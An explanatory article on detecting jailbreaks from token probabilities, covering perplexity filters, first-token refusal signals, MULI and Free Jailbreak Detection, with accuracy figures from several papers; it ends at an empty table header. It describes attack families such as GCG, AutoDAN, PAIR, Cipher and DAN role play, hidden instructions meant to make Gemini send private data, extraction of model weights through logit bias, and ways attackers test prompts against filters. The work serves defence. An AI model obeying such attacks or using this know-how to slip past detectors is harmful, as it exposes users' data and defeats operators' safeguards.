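# Detecting adversarial prompts from token probabilities, and the limits on access to them

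## Token probabilities, adversarial prompts and who can see what

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most users see only the picked tokens. The probabilities also show how many other continuations were plausible, how close the two most likely tokens were in probability, and how improbable the user's own prompt was.

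Companies train these models to refuse some requests, and the businesses that build on them add their own rules. An adversarial prompt is an input built to make a model do what its training or its operator forbids. It is usually called a jailbreak when the aim is to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. Since about 2023, researchers have found traces of adversarial prompts in the token probabilities and used those traces to build detectors, which are rules or classifiers that flag a prompt, or an answer in progress, as adversarial or unsafe.

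Much of the appeal of detecting adversarial prompts from token probabilities is that it takes very little extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, timed the open model Llama 2 on a set of benign prompts. It took 394 seconds with no detector, 396 with theirs, and 1,568 with a rival method that runs ten altered copies of each prompt. But the same probabilities can also help people copy a model, read its confidential instructions or attack it, so providers return few of them or none.

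### From hidden state to probabilities

The network turns the text it is given into a hidden state, a list of numbers it uses to predict the next token. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) write the model's last step as softmax(W · g(p)), where p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden state, and W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the hidden state by a token's row gives that token's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The LLaMA models they cite have hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 entries and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the list of logits is much longer than the hidden state. Much of what outsiders can extract from exposed probabilities follows from this difference in length.

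Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total, which makes them add up to 1. An optional setting, the temperature T, divides the logits beforehand. For a token i with logit zᵢ:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for":

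| Next word | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 10 | Log-probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 | −0.81 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 | −1.11 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −1.91 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 | −2.51 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely word and a high one spreads it more evenly, but the order of the four words never changes. The order of two prompts can change, however, if a detector ranks them by the probability of their top token. Chen and colleagues give a toy case with logits of 10, 9 and 1 for one prompt and 10, 8 and 8 for another. At T = 1 the top tokens have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.79, and at T = 2 they have 0.62 and 0.58. The ranking flips because the higher temperature shrinks the gaps between logits, so that the two tokens with logits of 8 together reduce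 the top token's probability more than the single token with a logit of 9 does. A detector's designer can therefore choose the temperature that suits the detector, whatever setting the service uses to generate text.

The last column of the table gives the natural logarithm of each probability, called a log-probability or logprob. APIs (the interfaces through which other companies' software sends prompts to a model) report probabilities in this form. A logprob of zero means the token was certain, and lower values mean less likely tokens. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the logprob of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' logprobs.

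In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a Google guide for developers, Dong (2025) has Gemini label a lukewarm remark about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. The sample output gives "Neutral" a log-probability of −0.0214 (about 97.9%), "Positive" −4.8219 (about 0.8%) and "Negative" −5.6293 (about 0.4%). People in the field call the top figure the model's confidence. Confidence here means how concentrated the distribution is, so a model can be confident and still be wrong.

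Entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution rather than the height of its peak:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when every token has an equal share. For the four words above it is 1.21 at T = 1 and 0.93 at T = 0.5, against a maximum of 1.39. Two distributions with the same top probability can differ a lot in entropy, depending on whether the remainder sits on one rival or on a thousand. (Perplexity, a relative of entropy, scores how improbable a given text is.)

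Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, compared the entropy of the first answer token across 1,000 randomly chosen benign and attacked prompts. Benign prompts usually left one or two likely candidates for that token, while attacked prompts left more and had higher entropy. This is a tendency across the sample, with exceptions large enough to matter.

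### What the adversarial prompts look like

Papers on detection draw on a common stock of attacks, which go by the names of the methods that produce them.

A Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) prompt is a plain harmful request followed by a string of word fragments and punctuation that means nothing to a human reader. A program adjusts the string to make the target model more likely to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. People can usually spot these prompts at a glance. The prompts are also fragile, and Candogan and colleagues cite several studies in which small random edits sharply reduced the attack's success.

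AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP prompts read as ordinary prose, so a filter that looks for gibberish misses them. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate texts, to produce a readable preamble to the request. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target model complies. PAP rewrites the request using the kinds of persuasion people use on each other.

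Cipher prompts, by contrast, follow a fixed template that assigns the model a role, shows it a few enciphered examples, and puts the request in the same form. Chen and colleagues class them as "mismatched generalization", a term they take from Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. It means that the model learned to read codes and rare languages from its initial training data, but its safety training covered a much narrower range of text. The companion term, "competing objectives", describes prompts such as AutoDAN's that set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.

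Other adversarial prompts use handwritten role play. The best known example, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), asks the model to play a character with no rules. Prompts like this are fluent because people wrote them. Chen and colleagues test 28 handwritten attacks, including role play and other tricks, and sort them under the same two headings.

Instructions hidden in documents, usually called indirect prompt injection, are a separate problem. The attacker plants a sentence addressed to the model in a web page, an email or a file, and a model reads it while working for an innocent user. The sentence may be fluent, short and harmless on its face ("forward this to the following address"), and its source is the only thing wrong with it. The attacks that Chen's and Candogan's groups collected are jailbreaks in the user's own message, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well hidden instructions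 can be detected.

### Reading a detector's accuracy

Most detectors reduce a prompt to a single score and flag the prompt when the score crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues' simplest rule uses the probability of the most likely first token of the answer as the score, and classifies the prompt as a jailbreak if that probability is below the threshold.

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial prompts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Loosening the threshold raises both. Even a 1% false positive rate means that a service receiving a million benign prompts a day wrongly flags 10,000 of them.

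The choice of test prompts also matters. Candogan and colleagues sensibly kept only attacks that had succeeded against the model in question, but this left just 40 attack prompts for GPT-4. Each prompt therefore accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the true positive rate on that model.

AUC measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial prompt as more suspicious than a random benign one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. But AUC includes performance at thresholds that no operator would tolerate, so a detector with a high AUC can still catch few attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

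An AUC far below 0.5 means that a detector separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues scored Cipher prompts by perplexity, on the usual assumption that attacks are improbable text, and got an AUC of 0.007 with Llama 2 7B (the version with seven billion parameters). The Cipher prompts, which use a fixed template, had lower perplexity than the benign prompts in more than 99% of pairs, so reversing the rule would give an AUC of 0.993. For the handwritten competing-objectives prompts, perplexity on the same model gave an AUC of 0.53, which means the score holds almost no information and reversing the rule would not help.

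Reversing the rule works only for someone who knows which attack to expect. GCG's gibberish has high perplexity, so a detector reversed to catch Cipher would miss GCG. The right direction also varies between models. When the same group used the probability of the first answer token, after temperature scaling, AutoDAN prompts gave an AUC of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B and 0.047 on another open model, Vicuna 13B. On Vicuna, the attacks nearly always produced a more confident first token than the benign prompts did, which is the opposite of the pattern Candogan's group saw in entropy. This may be because AutoDAN's search rewards prompts that make a chosen opening likely. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn the right direction for a given model, but only from past attacks.

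### The provider, the developer and the attacker

Which of these scores someone can compute depends on their access to the model. The provider, the company that runs the model, can see every logit at every position, as well as the hidden states and the rest of the model's internals. Some detectors need this internal access. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes one that converts the values at a model's intermediate layers into token probabilities, a technique known as the logit lens, and tracks how the entropy changes from layer to layer. Only the provider can do this for a closed model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama has the same access to their copy as a provider would.

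A developer who builds a product on someone else's model sees only what the API returns, which is always the text and sometimes, under top-k access, the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position. Dong describes an API that returned the chosen token and up to 20 alternatives, but the rules differ between providers and keep changing. Twenty tokens are a tiny fraction of a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, but they often hold nearly all the probability. In the restaurant example, three tokens cover 99% of it. From such data, a developer can read the confidence of the first token exactly but can only estimate the entropy, because the API doesn't show how the remaining probability is distributed. Chen and colleagues ran their detector on ChatGPT through its API. They could not run GradSafe, one of the methods they compared it with, because GradSafe needs gradients, which require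 access to the model's weights.

The attacker is often an ordinary API customer. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who has no prior knowledge of the model's parameters and who sends prompts and reads the responses without measuring how long they take. For under $20 in API fees, they recovered the whole final matrix W (up to some unavoidable ambiguity) of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The method needs at least as many full sets of logits as the hidden state has entries, 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The API returned only the top few log-probabilities, so they pieced each set together from many queries using logit bias, a setting that lets a user raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens.

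Log-probabilities also help with the attack itself. A refusal tells an attacker only that a prompt failed. The probability of an agreeable first token tells the attacker how nearly it worked, and automated jailbreaks are searches that improve on exactly that kind of score. An API that returns log-probabilities to every paying customer has no way of returning them only to the well-meaning ones, unless the provider vets its customers. (The author of a hidden instruction is a partial exception. That person may never see the model's answer, but can still rehearse on an account of their own.)

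Providers have given few reasons for withholding token probabilities. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, suppose that the main reason is that full distributions are large and expensive to send, and that fear of abuse comes second. Customers could use full outputs to reconstruct a hidden prompt or for distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Finlayson and colleagues would still prefer that providers keep some access open, because outsiders can use the same data to check which model an API is serving and whether the provider has changed it without notice.

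A provider can still run a detector on its own logits and return only text. Detection and secrecy conflict only when someone else has to do the detecting or checking, such as a developer with stricter rules than the provider's or an outside evaluator. It is less clear how much an attacker's access to the model matters. Chen and colleagues designed attacks to evade their own detector on Vicuna 7B. Attacks made with full access to the model lowered the detector's AUC to 0.48, no better than guessing, while attacks prepared on a different model and then transferred left it at about 0.9. The experiment did not test a customer who can see twenty log-probabilities per token, whose access falls between those two cases.

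## Scoring how improbable the prompt itself is

The oldest detector of this kind scores the prompt without using the answer. A language model can assign probabilities to text it did not write, so the detector uses one to compute the probability of each token in the prompt given the tokens before it. Most tokens in a GCG suffix should get very low probabilities.

### Perplexity, whole and in windows

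Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number. For a prompt x with t tokens:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A prompt's perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens. The simplest filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

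The trouble with an average is that a long stretch of normal text can hide a short stretch of nonsense. A windowed filter cuts the prompt into chunks, computes the perplexity of each, and flags the prompt if any chunk scores too high. Suppose someone writes a 20-token request for an email to a landlord and adds 10 tokens of gibberish. With invented but round numbers:

| Text scored | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
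|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–10 (request) | −3 | 20 |
| Tokens 11–20 (request) | −3 | 20 |
| Tokens 21–30 (gibberish) | −9 | 8,103 |
| Whole prompt | −5 | 148 |

At a threshold of 1,000, the plain filter passes this prompt and the windowed filter flags it. If the request were 200 tokens long, the perplexity of the whole prompt would fall to 27, but the last window would still score 8,103. However, any ten improbable tokens in a row, such as a serial number or a web address, can also trigger the windowed filter.

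### Gibberish suffixes and false alarms

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both filters on GCG attacks against five small open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. A harmful request with no suffix therefore always passes, and only the model's safety training can stop it. The windowed filter, which used ten-token chunks and a threshold chosen the same way, caught every GCG prompt on all five models. The plain filter caught every prompt on four models and missed 1% on the fifth.

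Jain and colleagues then ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. On average, the plain filter flagged 6% of them and the windowed filter 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% on ChatGLM to 16% on Guanaco. They called losing one ordinary query in ten "untenable", and suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence or using the flags to help identify malicious users, instead of refusing to answer.

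Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, looked more closely at the false alarms. They scored prompts with GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, and compared 1,407 GCG prompts and 79 handwritten jailbreaks with about 175,000 benign prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But some benign prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, and tended to contain code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English.

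A single typo can push a short prompt's perplexity above a detection threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found was 997, so a filter using it would flag the misspelled sentence even though it is harmless. The typo has a large effect because a four-word sentence has few other tokens to average it out.

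To address this, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on only perplexity and token count. Length helps because the suffix makes GCG prompts long, while many of the benign prompts with very high perplexity were very short. Such a classifier can learn to treat a perplexity of 1,000 as suspicious in a forty-word prompt but not in a four-word one.

The measure of improvement is the F2 score, 5PR / (4P + R), where R is the true positive rate and P is the share of flagged prompts that are adversarial. It gives more weight to R, so missed attacks lower the score more than false alarms do. A threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2% on the test set, and the two-number classifier scored 94.2%. Without the handwritten jailbreaks, the scores were 91.6% and 99.1%. These figures imply fewer than one false alarm per thousand benign prompts, compared with one in ten before.

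That result is probably close to a best case, though. Two thirds of the benign prompts came from a single dataset of instructions, and the training and test GCG prompts came from the same batch. In the test, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts and none of the 23 handwritten ones.

Some products now include perplexity filters. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the documentation for a library of chatbot safeguards called NeMo Guardrails, describes a rule that computes the perplexity of a prompt's beginning and end, and applies only to text of more than 20 words. NVIDIA reports that it catches 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks with a false positive rate of 0.04%. But the default threshold of 1,845.65 is the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, and almost any detector would catch 49 of 50 with a threshold set that way. The false positive rate is more informative, but it applies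 to English, and NVIDIA warns of significantly more false alarms on code and other languages.

A developer also cannot copy a threshold from one scoring model to another. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) raises this objection and adds that the scores are hard to interpret. It replaces the language model with a lookup table for n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* keeps the language model but judges each token in the context of its neighbours, so that it can locate the suspicious part of a prompt. Both methods refine the same idea, that attacks are improbable text.

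### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Many attacks use text that is not improbable. Chen and colleagues used perplexity as a baseline when they tested Free Jailbreak Detection, their method based on the first token of the answer. The table gives perplexity's AUC across the six open models they attacked, except for PAIR, where the figures are for two sizes of Llama 2.

| Attack | AUC of perplexity |
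|---|---|
| GCG | 0.96–0.99 |
| AutoDAN | 0.70–0.82 |
| Handwritten, mismatched generalization | 0.68–0.69 |
| Handwritten, competing objectives | 0.49–0.53 |
| PAIR (Llama 2 7B and 13B) | 0.27 and 0.11 |
| Cipher | 0.007–0.027 |

Perplexity beat Free Jailbreak Detection on GCG prompts for four of the six models. The results worsen quickly below the first row of the table. Even the respectable-looking AutoDAN scores are of little practical use. On Llama 2 7B, a threshold that caught 93% of AutoDAN prompts also flagged 30% of benign ones.

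PAIR prompts, like Cipher prompts, score as less improbable than ordinary ones. For PAIR, this is probably because machine-written prose is easier for another model to predict than what people type. Perplexity measures predictability, and even strange text can be very predictable if it repeats itself. Alon and Kamfonas had suggested trying their approach on enciphered prompts, on the reasonable guess that these would look as bizarre as GCG's. But in their own data, prompts that ended in 20 spaced exclamation marks, the string from which the GCG search starts, had perplexities below 18.

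The AUC also depends on the benign prompts in the comparison. Chen and colleagues note that their benign prompts had fairly high perplexity, which helps explain why the filter was "essentially performing reverse detection". The reversal might be weaker for a service whose customers write long, polished prompts.

NeMo Guardrails includes a second rule that, in effect, looks for suspiciously predictable prompts instead. It divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, which belong to long and fluent text. NVIDIA reports that, at the default setting, the rule catches 31% of a mixed collection of jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of benign prompts. Many of the false alarms resemble system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives its chatbot. This is to be expected, because careful instructions are also long and fluent.

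*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a simpler way to detect enciphered prompts, which is to count characters per token and needs no probabilities. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives a string its own token only if the string was common enough in the tokenizer's training data. Ordinary words therefore take one or a few tokens, while enciphered words split into many short ones. The method works only on visibly encoded text, so it doesn't detect prompts that rely on role play or persuasion.

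Google DeepMind found the same split between readable and unreadable attacks when it tested defences for Gemini (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The attacks were instructions hidden in emails and calendar entries that tried to make the model send a user's private data to the attacker. The filter could score the retrieved text separately from the user's own words, an advantage that jailbreak filters lack. Of the three attack programs, Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write ordinary sentences. The team set the filter to a false positive rate of 1%.

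| Attack | Flagged, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Flagged, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Attack success on Gemini 2.0 Flash, no defence | Attack success on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 75% | 68.75% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Actor Critic | 0% | 0% | 96.8% | 65.4% |
| TAP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |

On the two Gemini 1.5 models, the filter caught most of the unreadable attacks and none of the readable ones. (The unreadable sample may have been small, since 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16.) For these models, Shi and colleagues counted the share of attack texts that the filter flagged, but for Gemini 2.0 they reported the success rate of the single best attack text. One effective string that slipped past the filter was therefore enough to keep the Beam Search figure near 98%, even if the filter caught most of the others. The second measure is closer to an attacker's situation, because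 an attacker can reuse whichever string works. None of these attack texts had been tuned to evade the filter, as adaptive attacks are, which would be a harder test.

### Why developers run a second model

A provider can compute a prompt's perplexity with little or no extra computation, as Shi and colleagues point out. A developer who uses the model through an API usually cannot, because chat APIs that offer log-probabilities tend to return them only for the answer. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide to its Chat Completions API, describes log-probabilities for "each output token". Together AI and DeepInfra, two companies that host open-weight models, document the same arrangement, with up to 20 alternatives for each generated token.

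OpenAI's Completions API could once return a prompt with its log-probabilities. In 2023 OpenAI labelled the API "legacy" and said it did not plan to release new models publicly through it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the three models that replaced the original ones.

Developers who run an open-weight model themselves have more options. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, a guide from a maker of AI chips, lists log-probabilities for prompt tokens as an extension from vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. In the guide's sample output, the word "system", part of the boilerplate that chat software adds around a conversation, has a log-probability of −11.96, or about 1 in 156,000, and ranks 8,063rd among the candidate tokens. Anyone who scores prompts this way should leave out the boilerplate, because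 it would inflate the perplexity of every short message.

Developers who can't get a prompt's token probabilities from their chatbot's own model need a second model to score it. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, the chatbot answers through OpenAI's API while a separate copy of GPT-2 Large scores each incoming prompt. The filter stops a GCG-style request before the software calls OpenAI's model, so blocked prompts incur no API fees. However, the check delays every prompt that passes. In the recommended setup, NVIDIA measured an average delay of 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU.

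The second model's probabilities also differ from those of the chatbot's own model. GPT-2 learned mainly from English web pages, so it can assign a high perplexity to a routine question in Korean that the chatbot's model would predict easily. Attackers can download GPT-2 too, and check a prompt's score before sending it. Relying on a second model also adds another point of failure. If NeMo Guardrails cannot reach the scoring model, it logs the failure but lets the prompt through without returning an error, so a developer who isn't watching the logs may not notice that the filter has stopped working.

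## Confidence and refusal in the first token of the answer

A detector can avoid the problem of readable attacks by checking how the model starts to answer instead of how the prompt is worded. The model computes the probabilities of the first answer token as soon as it has processed the prompt, so a service that uses them can still block the request before the user sees any of the answer.

### Where a refusal starts

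Safety-trained models tend to refuse in stock phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models. Llama 2 7B opened its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying chatbots, reports that Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its answers to a set of harmful requests.

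The opening of an answer also largely determines the rest. Qi and colleagues found that a version of Llama 2 7B with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, since text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Conversely, when they made the safety-trained model's answers begin with the first few tokens of a harmful reply, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

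They attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help and then refuse. A model that already refuses from the first word also gets almost no training in stopping later. Safety training therefore changes the probabilities of the first few tokens much more than those of later ones.

The first word of a response doesn't always show whether the model is refusing, because "I" can begin "I cannot" or "I would be happy to". *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) compares harmful requests that a model refused with jailbreak versions that it answered. In about 10% of these pairs, both responses began with the same word. The probabilities behind that word carry more information. For example, if a model has a 3% chance of refusing one question and a one-in-a-million chance of refusing another,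 it will usually answer both, but the probabilities still distinguish them.

### From counting refusals to MULI

Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, turned this leftover chance of refusing into a detector called MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection). They began with the probability of refusal, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to a prompt is a refusal. To estimate it, they had Llama 2 generate 100 answers to each prompt and counted the ones that began with a stock refusal phrase. (*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) uses a cheaper estimate. It asks the model whether it would comply and reads the probabilities of the two options, but warns that nobody has validated the result.)

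Counting refusals classified about 80% of 100 benign and 100 toxic prompts correctly. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught no toxic prompts, probably because Llama 2 refused some of the benign prompts all 100 times. No toxic prompt can score higher than that, so any threshold that caught toxic prompts would also flag those benign ones. Generating 100 answers to every prompt would also be far too slow for a live service.

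The group's shortcut was to add up the probabilities of the first tokens that usually lead to a refusal:

P(refusal token | x) = Σₜ p(t | x), for t in a list such as "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I"

The model already computes the first token's probabilities when it answers, and they have no sampling error. Hu and colleagues tested one token at a time and used its logit, which worked better than its probability. They allowed a false positive rate of 0.1%, which meant no false alarms because there were only 100 benign prompts. At that rate, they detected 5 of the 100 toxic prompts with the logit of "Sorry", 10 with "Cannot" and 24 with "I".

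MULI extends this to every token in the vocabulary and learns from examples how much each one should count. Its score is a weighted sum:

score(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢ · norm( ln pᵢ − ln(1 − pᵢ) )

Here pᵢ is the probability that token i comes first, and ln pᵢ − ln(1 − pᵢ) is the logarithm of its odds, or log-odds. The function "norm" rescales the log-odds using their mean and standard deviation in the training data. The weights wᵢ and the constant b come from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a yes-or-no classifier to labelled examples. The method is called sparse logistic regression because training adds a penalty, λ Σᵢ|wᵢ|, that pushes most weights close to zero. *The First to Know* (2024) had already trained linear classifiers on first-token logits for other tasks, using models that take images as well as text.

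The logarithms matter far more than the sparsity. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier caught 154 of 362 toxic prompts when it was given the logarithms of the probabilities, but only about one when it was given the plain probabilities. Much of the evidence apparently comes from tokens that the model would almost never pick. If the probability of "Cannot" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the probability itself hardly changes, but its logarithm rises by 4.6. Removing the sparsity penalty slightly raised the number of prompts caught at the same false positive rate.

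The learned weights partly fit the idea that MULI detects a suppressed refusal. With one training set, "Cannot" and "Unable" had weights in the top 1%, while the weight of "Sorry" was close to zero. With another, the weight of "Sorry" was in the top 3%.

### MULI's results at low false positive rates

Hu and colleagues trained and tested MULI on two collections of prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. They used 4,698 benign and 384 toxic prompts from ToxicChat for training, and 4,721 benign and 362 toxic prompts for testing. They also labelled a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M by hand, which gave 4,868 benign and 1,667 toxic prompts for training, and 5,221 benign and 1,798 toxic prompts for testing. They grouped similar prompts and put each group entirely in either the training or the test set, so that MULI could not score well by recognising near-copies.

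They compared MULI, running on Llama 2 7B, with OpenAI's Moderation API and with LlamaGuard, a guard model (a separate language model that judges prompts or answers). The table gives the share of toxic prompts each one caught.

| Test set and detector | 1% false positives | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat: MULI | 81.2% | 42.5% | 24.0% |
| ToxicChat: LlamaGuard | 49.7% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
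| ToxicChat: OpenAI Moderation API | 39.0% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M: MULI | 88.7% | 66.9% | 53.6% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M: LlamaGuard | 67.5% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M: OpenAI Moderation API | 81.6% | 63.7% | 57.0% |

MULI has a large lead on ToxicChat and doesn't require running a second model. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's classifier did about as well as MULI, which the group attributes to that dataset having fewer ambiguous prompts.

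The last column deserves little weight. With about 5,000 benign prompts, a false positive rate of 0.01% allows no false alarms, so each figure depends on the one benign prompt that the detector scored as most suspicious. For MULI on ToxicChat, that prompt was a request for "naughty lines" to say to a partner, and other people might well have labelled it differently.

MULI also had the advantage of training on prompts from the same source as the test. When the group trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M and tested it on ToxicChat, it caught 33.4% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, still far more than the other two detectors. When they trained it on ToxicChat and tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, it caught 31.3%, about half of what OpenAI's classifier caught on the same test set. The paper calls the loss slight, which seems to understate it.

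MULI's detection rate also depends on the model it uses. At the same false positive rate on ToxicChat, it caught 44% of toxic prompts with Llama 2 7B, 33% with Vicuna 7B and 29% with Llama 3 8B. With a compressed copy of Llama 2 7B, which stores its weights at lower precision to save memory, it caught only 18%. Across models, detection was better where resistance to handwritten jailbreaks was higher, as expected if MULI picks up a suppressed refusal.

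But that cannot be the whole explanation, because MULI also worked to some extent with GPT-2, which has no safety training and so no habit of refusing. With GPT-2, MULI caught 9.4% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than either LlamaGuard or OpenAI's classifier. More likely, different subjects lead to different next words, and the classifier learns which words tend to follow toxic text.

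MULI is designed to detect toxic prompts in general. Only 91 of the 362 toxic prompts in the ToxicChat test were jailbreaks, and the paper gives no separate figure for them. It mentions "inconspicuous jailbreaking attempts" among the toxic prompts that scored low, along with very long prompts that contained a little harmful text. The researchers did not test MULI against adversarial attacks.

A related experiment suggests how much a jailbreak can weaken the signal. *Before the Last Token* (2026) trains classifiers on the hidden state at the prompt's last token, the position from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. On three open models, the classifiers caught about 95% of plain harmful requests. For the same requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, the rate fell to 87% on Mistral 7B, 72% on Llama 3.1 8B and 64% on OLMo 3 7B. The classifiers also flagged between 23% and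 36% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The training data contained only plain harmful and benign prompts, so adding examples of jailbreaks might have helped.

### Free Jailbreak Detection

Chen and colleagues designed Free Jailbreak Detection specifically for jailbreaks. The method puts a short affirmative instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", in front of the user's prompt and runs the model as usual. It then applies a temperature to the logits for the first token of the answer and takes the largest resulting probability as its confidence score, regardless of which token has that probability.

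If the confidence is below a threshold, the service blocks the prompt. Otherwise the model finishes its answer and the user receives it. Because the method needs no second run, it added only about half a percent to Llama 2's running time.

The instruction should raise the model's confidence more on benign prompts than on jailbreaks. The group estimated how much each part of the input influenced the first token on Vicuna 7B, and the instruction had more influence when the prompt was benign. They argue that a jailbreak's text dominates the model's attention, so the instruction has little effect.

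The temperature addresses a different problem. Some models are almost certain of their first token whatever the prompt. On Llama 2 7B, the group reports a confidence of 0.9999777 for a benign prompt and 0.9999807 for an AutoDAN prompt, so the attack looks very slightly safer. At a temperature of 1.25, the values become 0.9998197 and 0.9998046, and the benign prompt correctly looks safer.

The group's earlier toy example, with logits of 10, 9 and 1 for one prompt and 10, 8 and 8 for another, helps show why. Dividing every term of the softmax formula by the top token's term gives a top probability of 1 / (1 + R), where R is the sum of the other tokens' terms divided by the top token's term.

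| Temperature | R for 10, 9, 1 | Confidence | R for 10, 8, 8 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e⁻¹ + e⁻⁹ = 0.368 | 0.731 | 2e⁻² = 0.271 | 0.787 |
| 2 | e⁻⁰·⁵ + e⁻⁴·⁵ = 0.618 | 0.618 | 2e⁻¹ = 0.736 | 0.576 |

The order flips at a temperature of about 1.45. At low temperatures, confidence depends almost entirely on the gap between the top token and its nearest rival. At high temperatures, the number of moderately likely rivals counts for more. If a jailbreak leaves many openings plausible and a benign prompt leaves one or two, a higher temperature should help to tell them apart. (The calculation needs every logit, so a developer with top-k access can only approximate it.)

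Chen and colleagues chose a temperature for each model using labelled training prompts, and the results only partly support that explanation. The best values were above 1 for four of the six models, but 0.79 for Guanaco 13B and 0.35 for Vicuna 13B, so on Vicuna 13B the useful information was mostly in the gap between the top two tokens. On Llama 2 7B, tuning on AutoDAN, Cipher or GCG prompts gave temperatures between 1.18 and 1.37, and the differences had almost no effect on the AUC.

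For AutoDAN prompts, the full method raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.96 on Llama 2 7B and from 0.05 to 0.94 on Vicuna 13B. On Guanaco 13B it fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75. The lower starting figures already include temperature scaling, so these changes come mostly from the instruction. An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each one contributes, separates the two:

| Attack and model | Neither addition | Temperature only | Instruction only | Both |
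|---|---|---|---|---|
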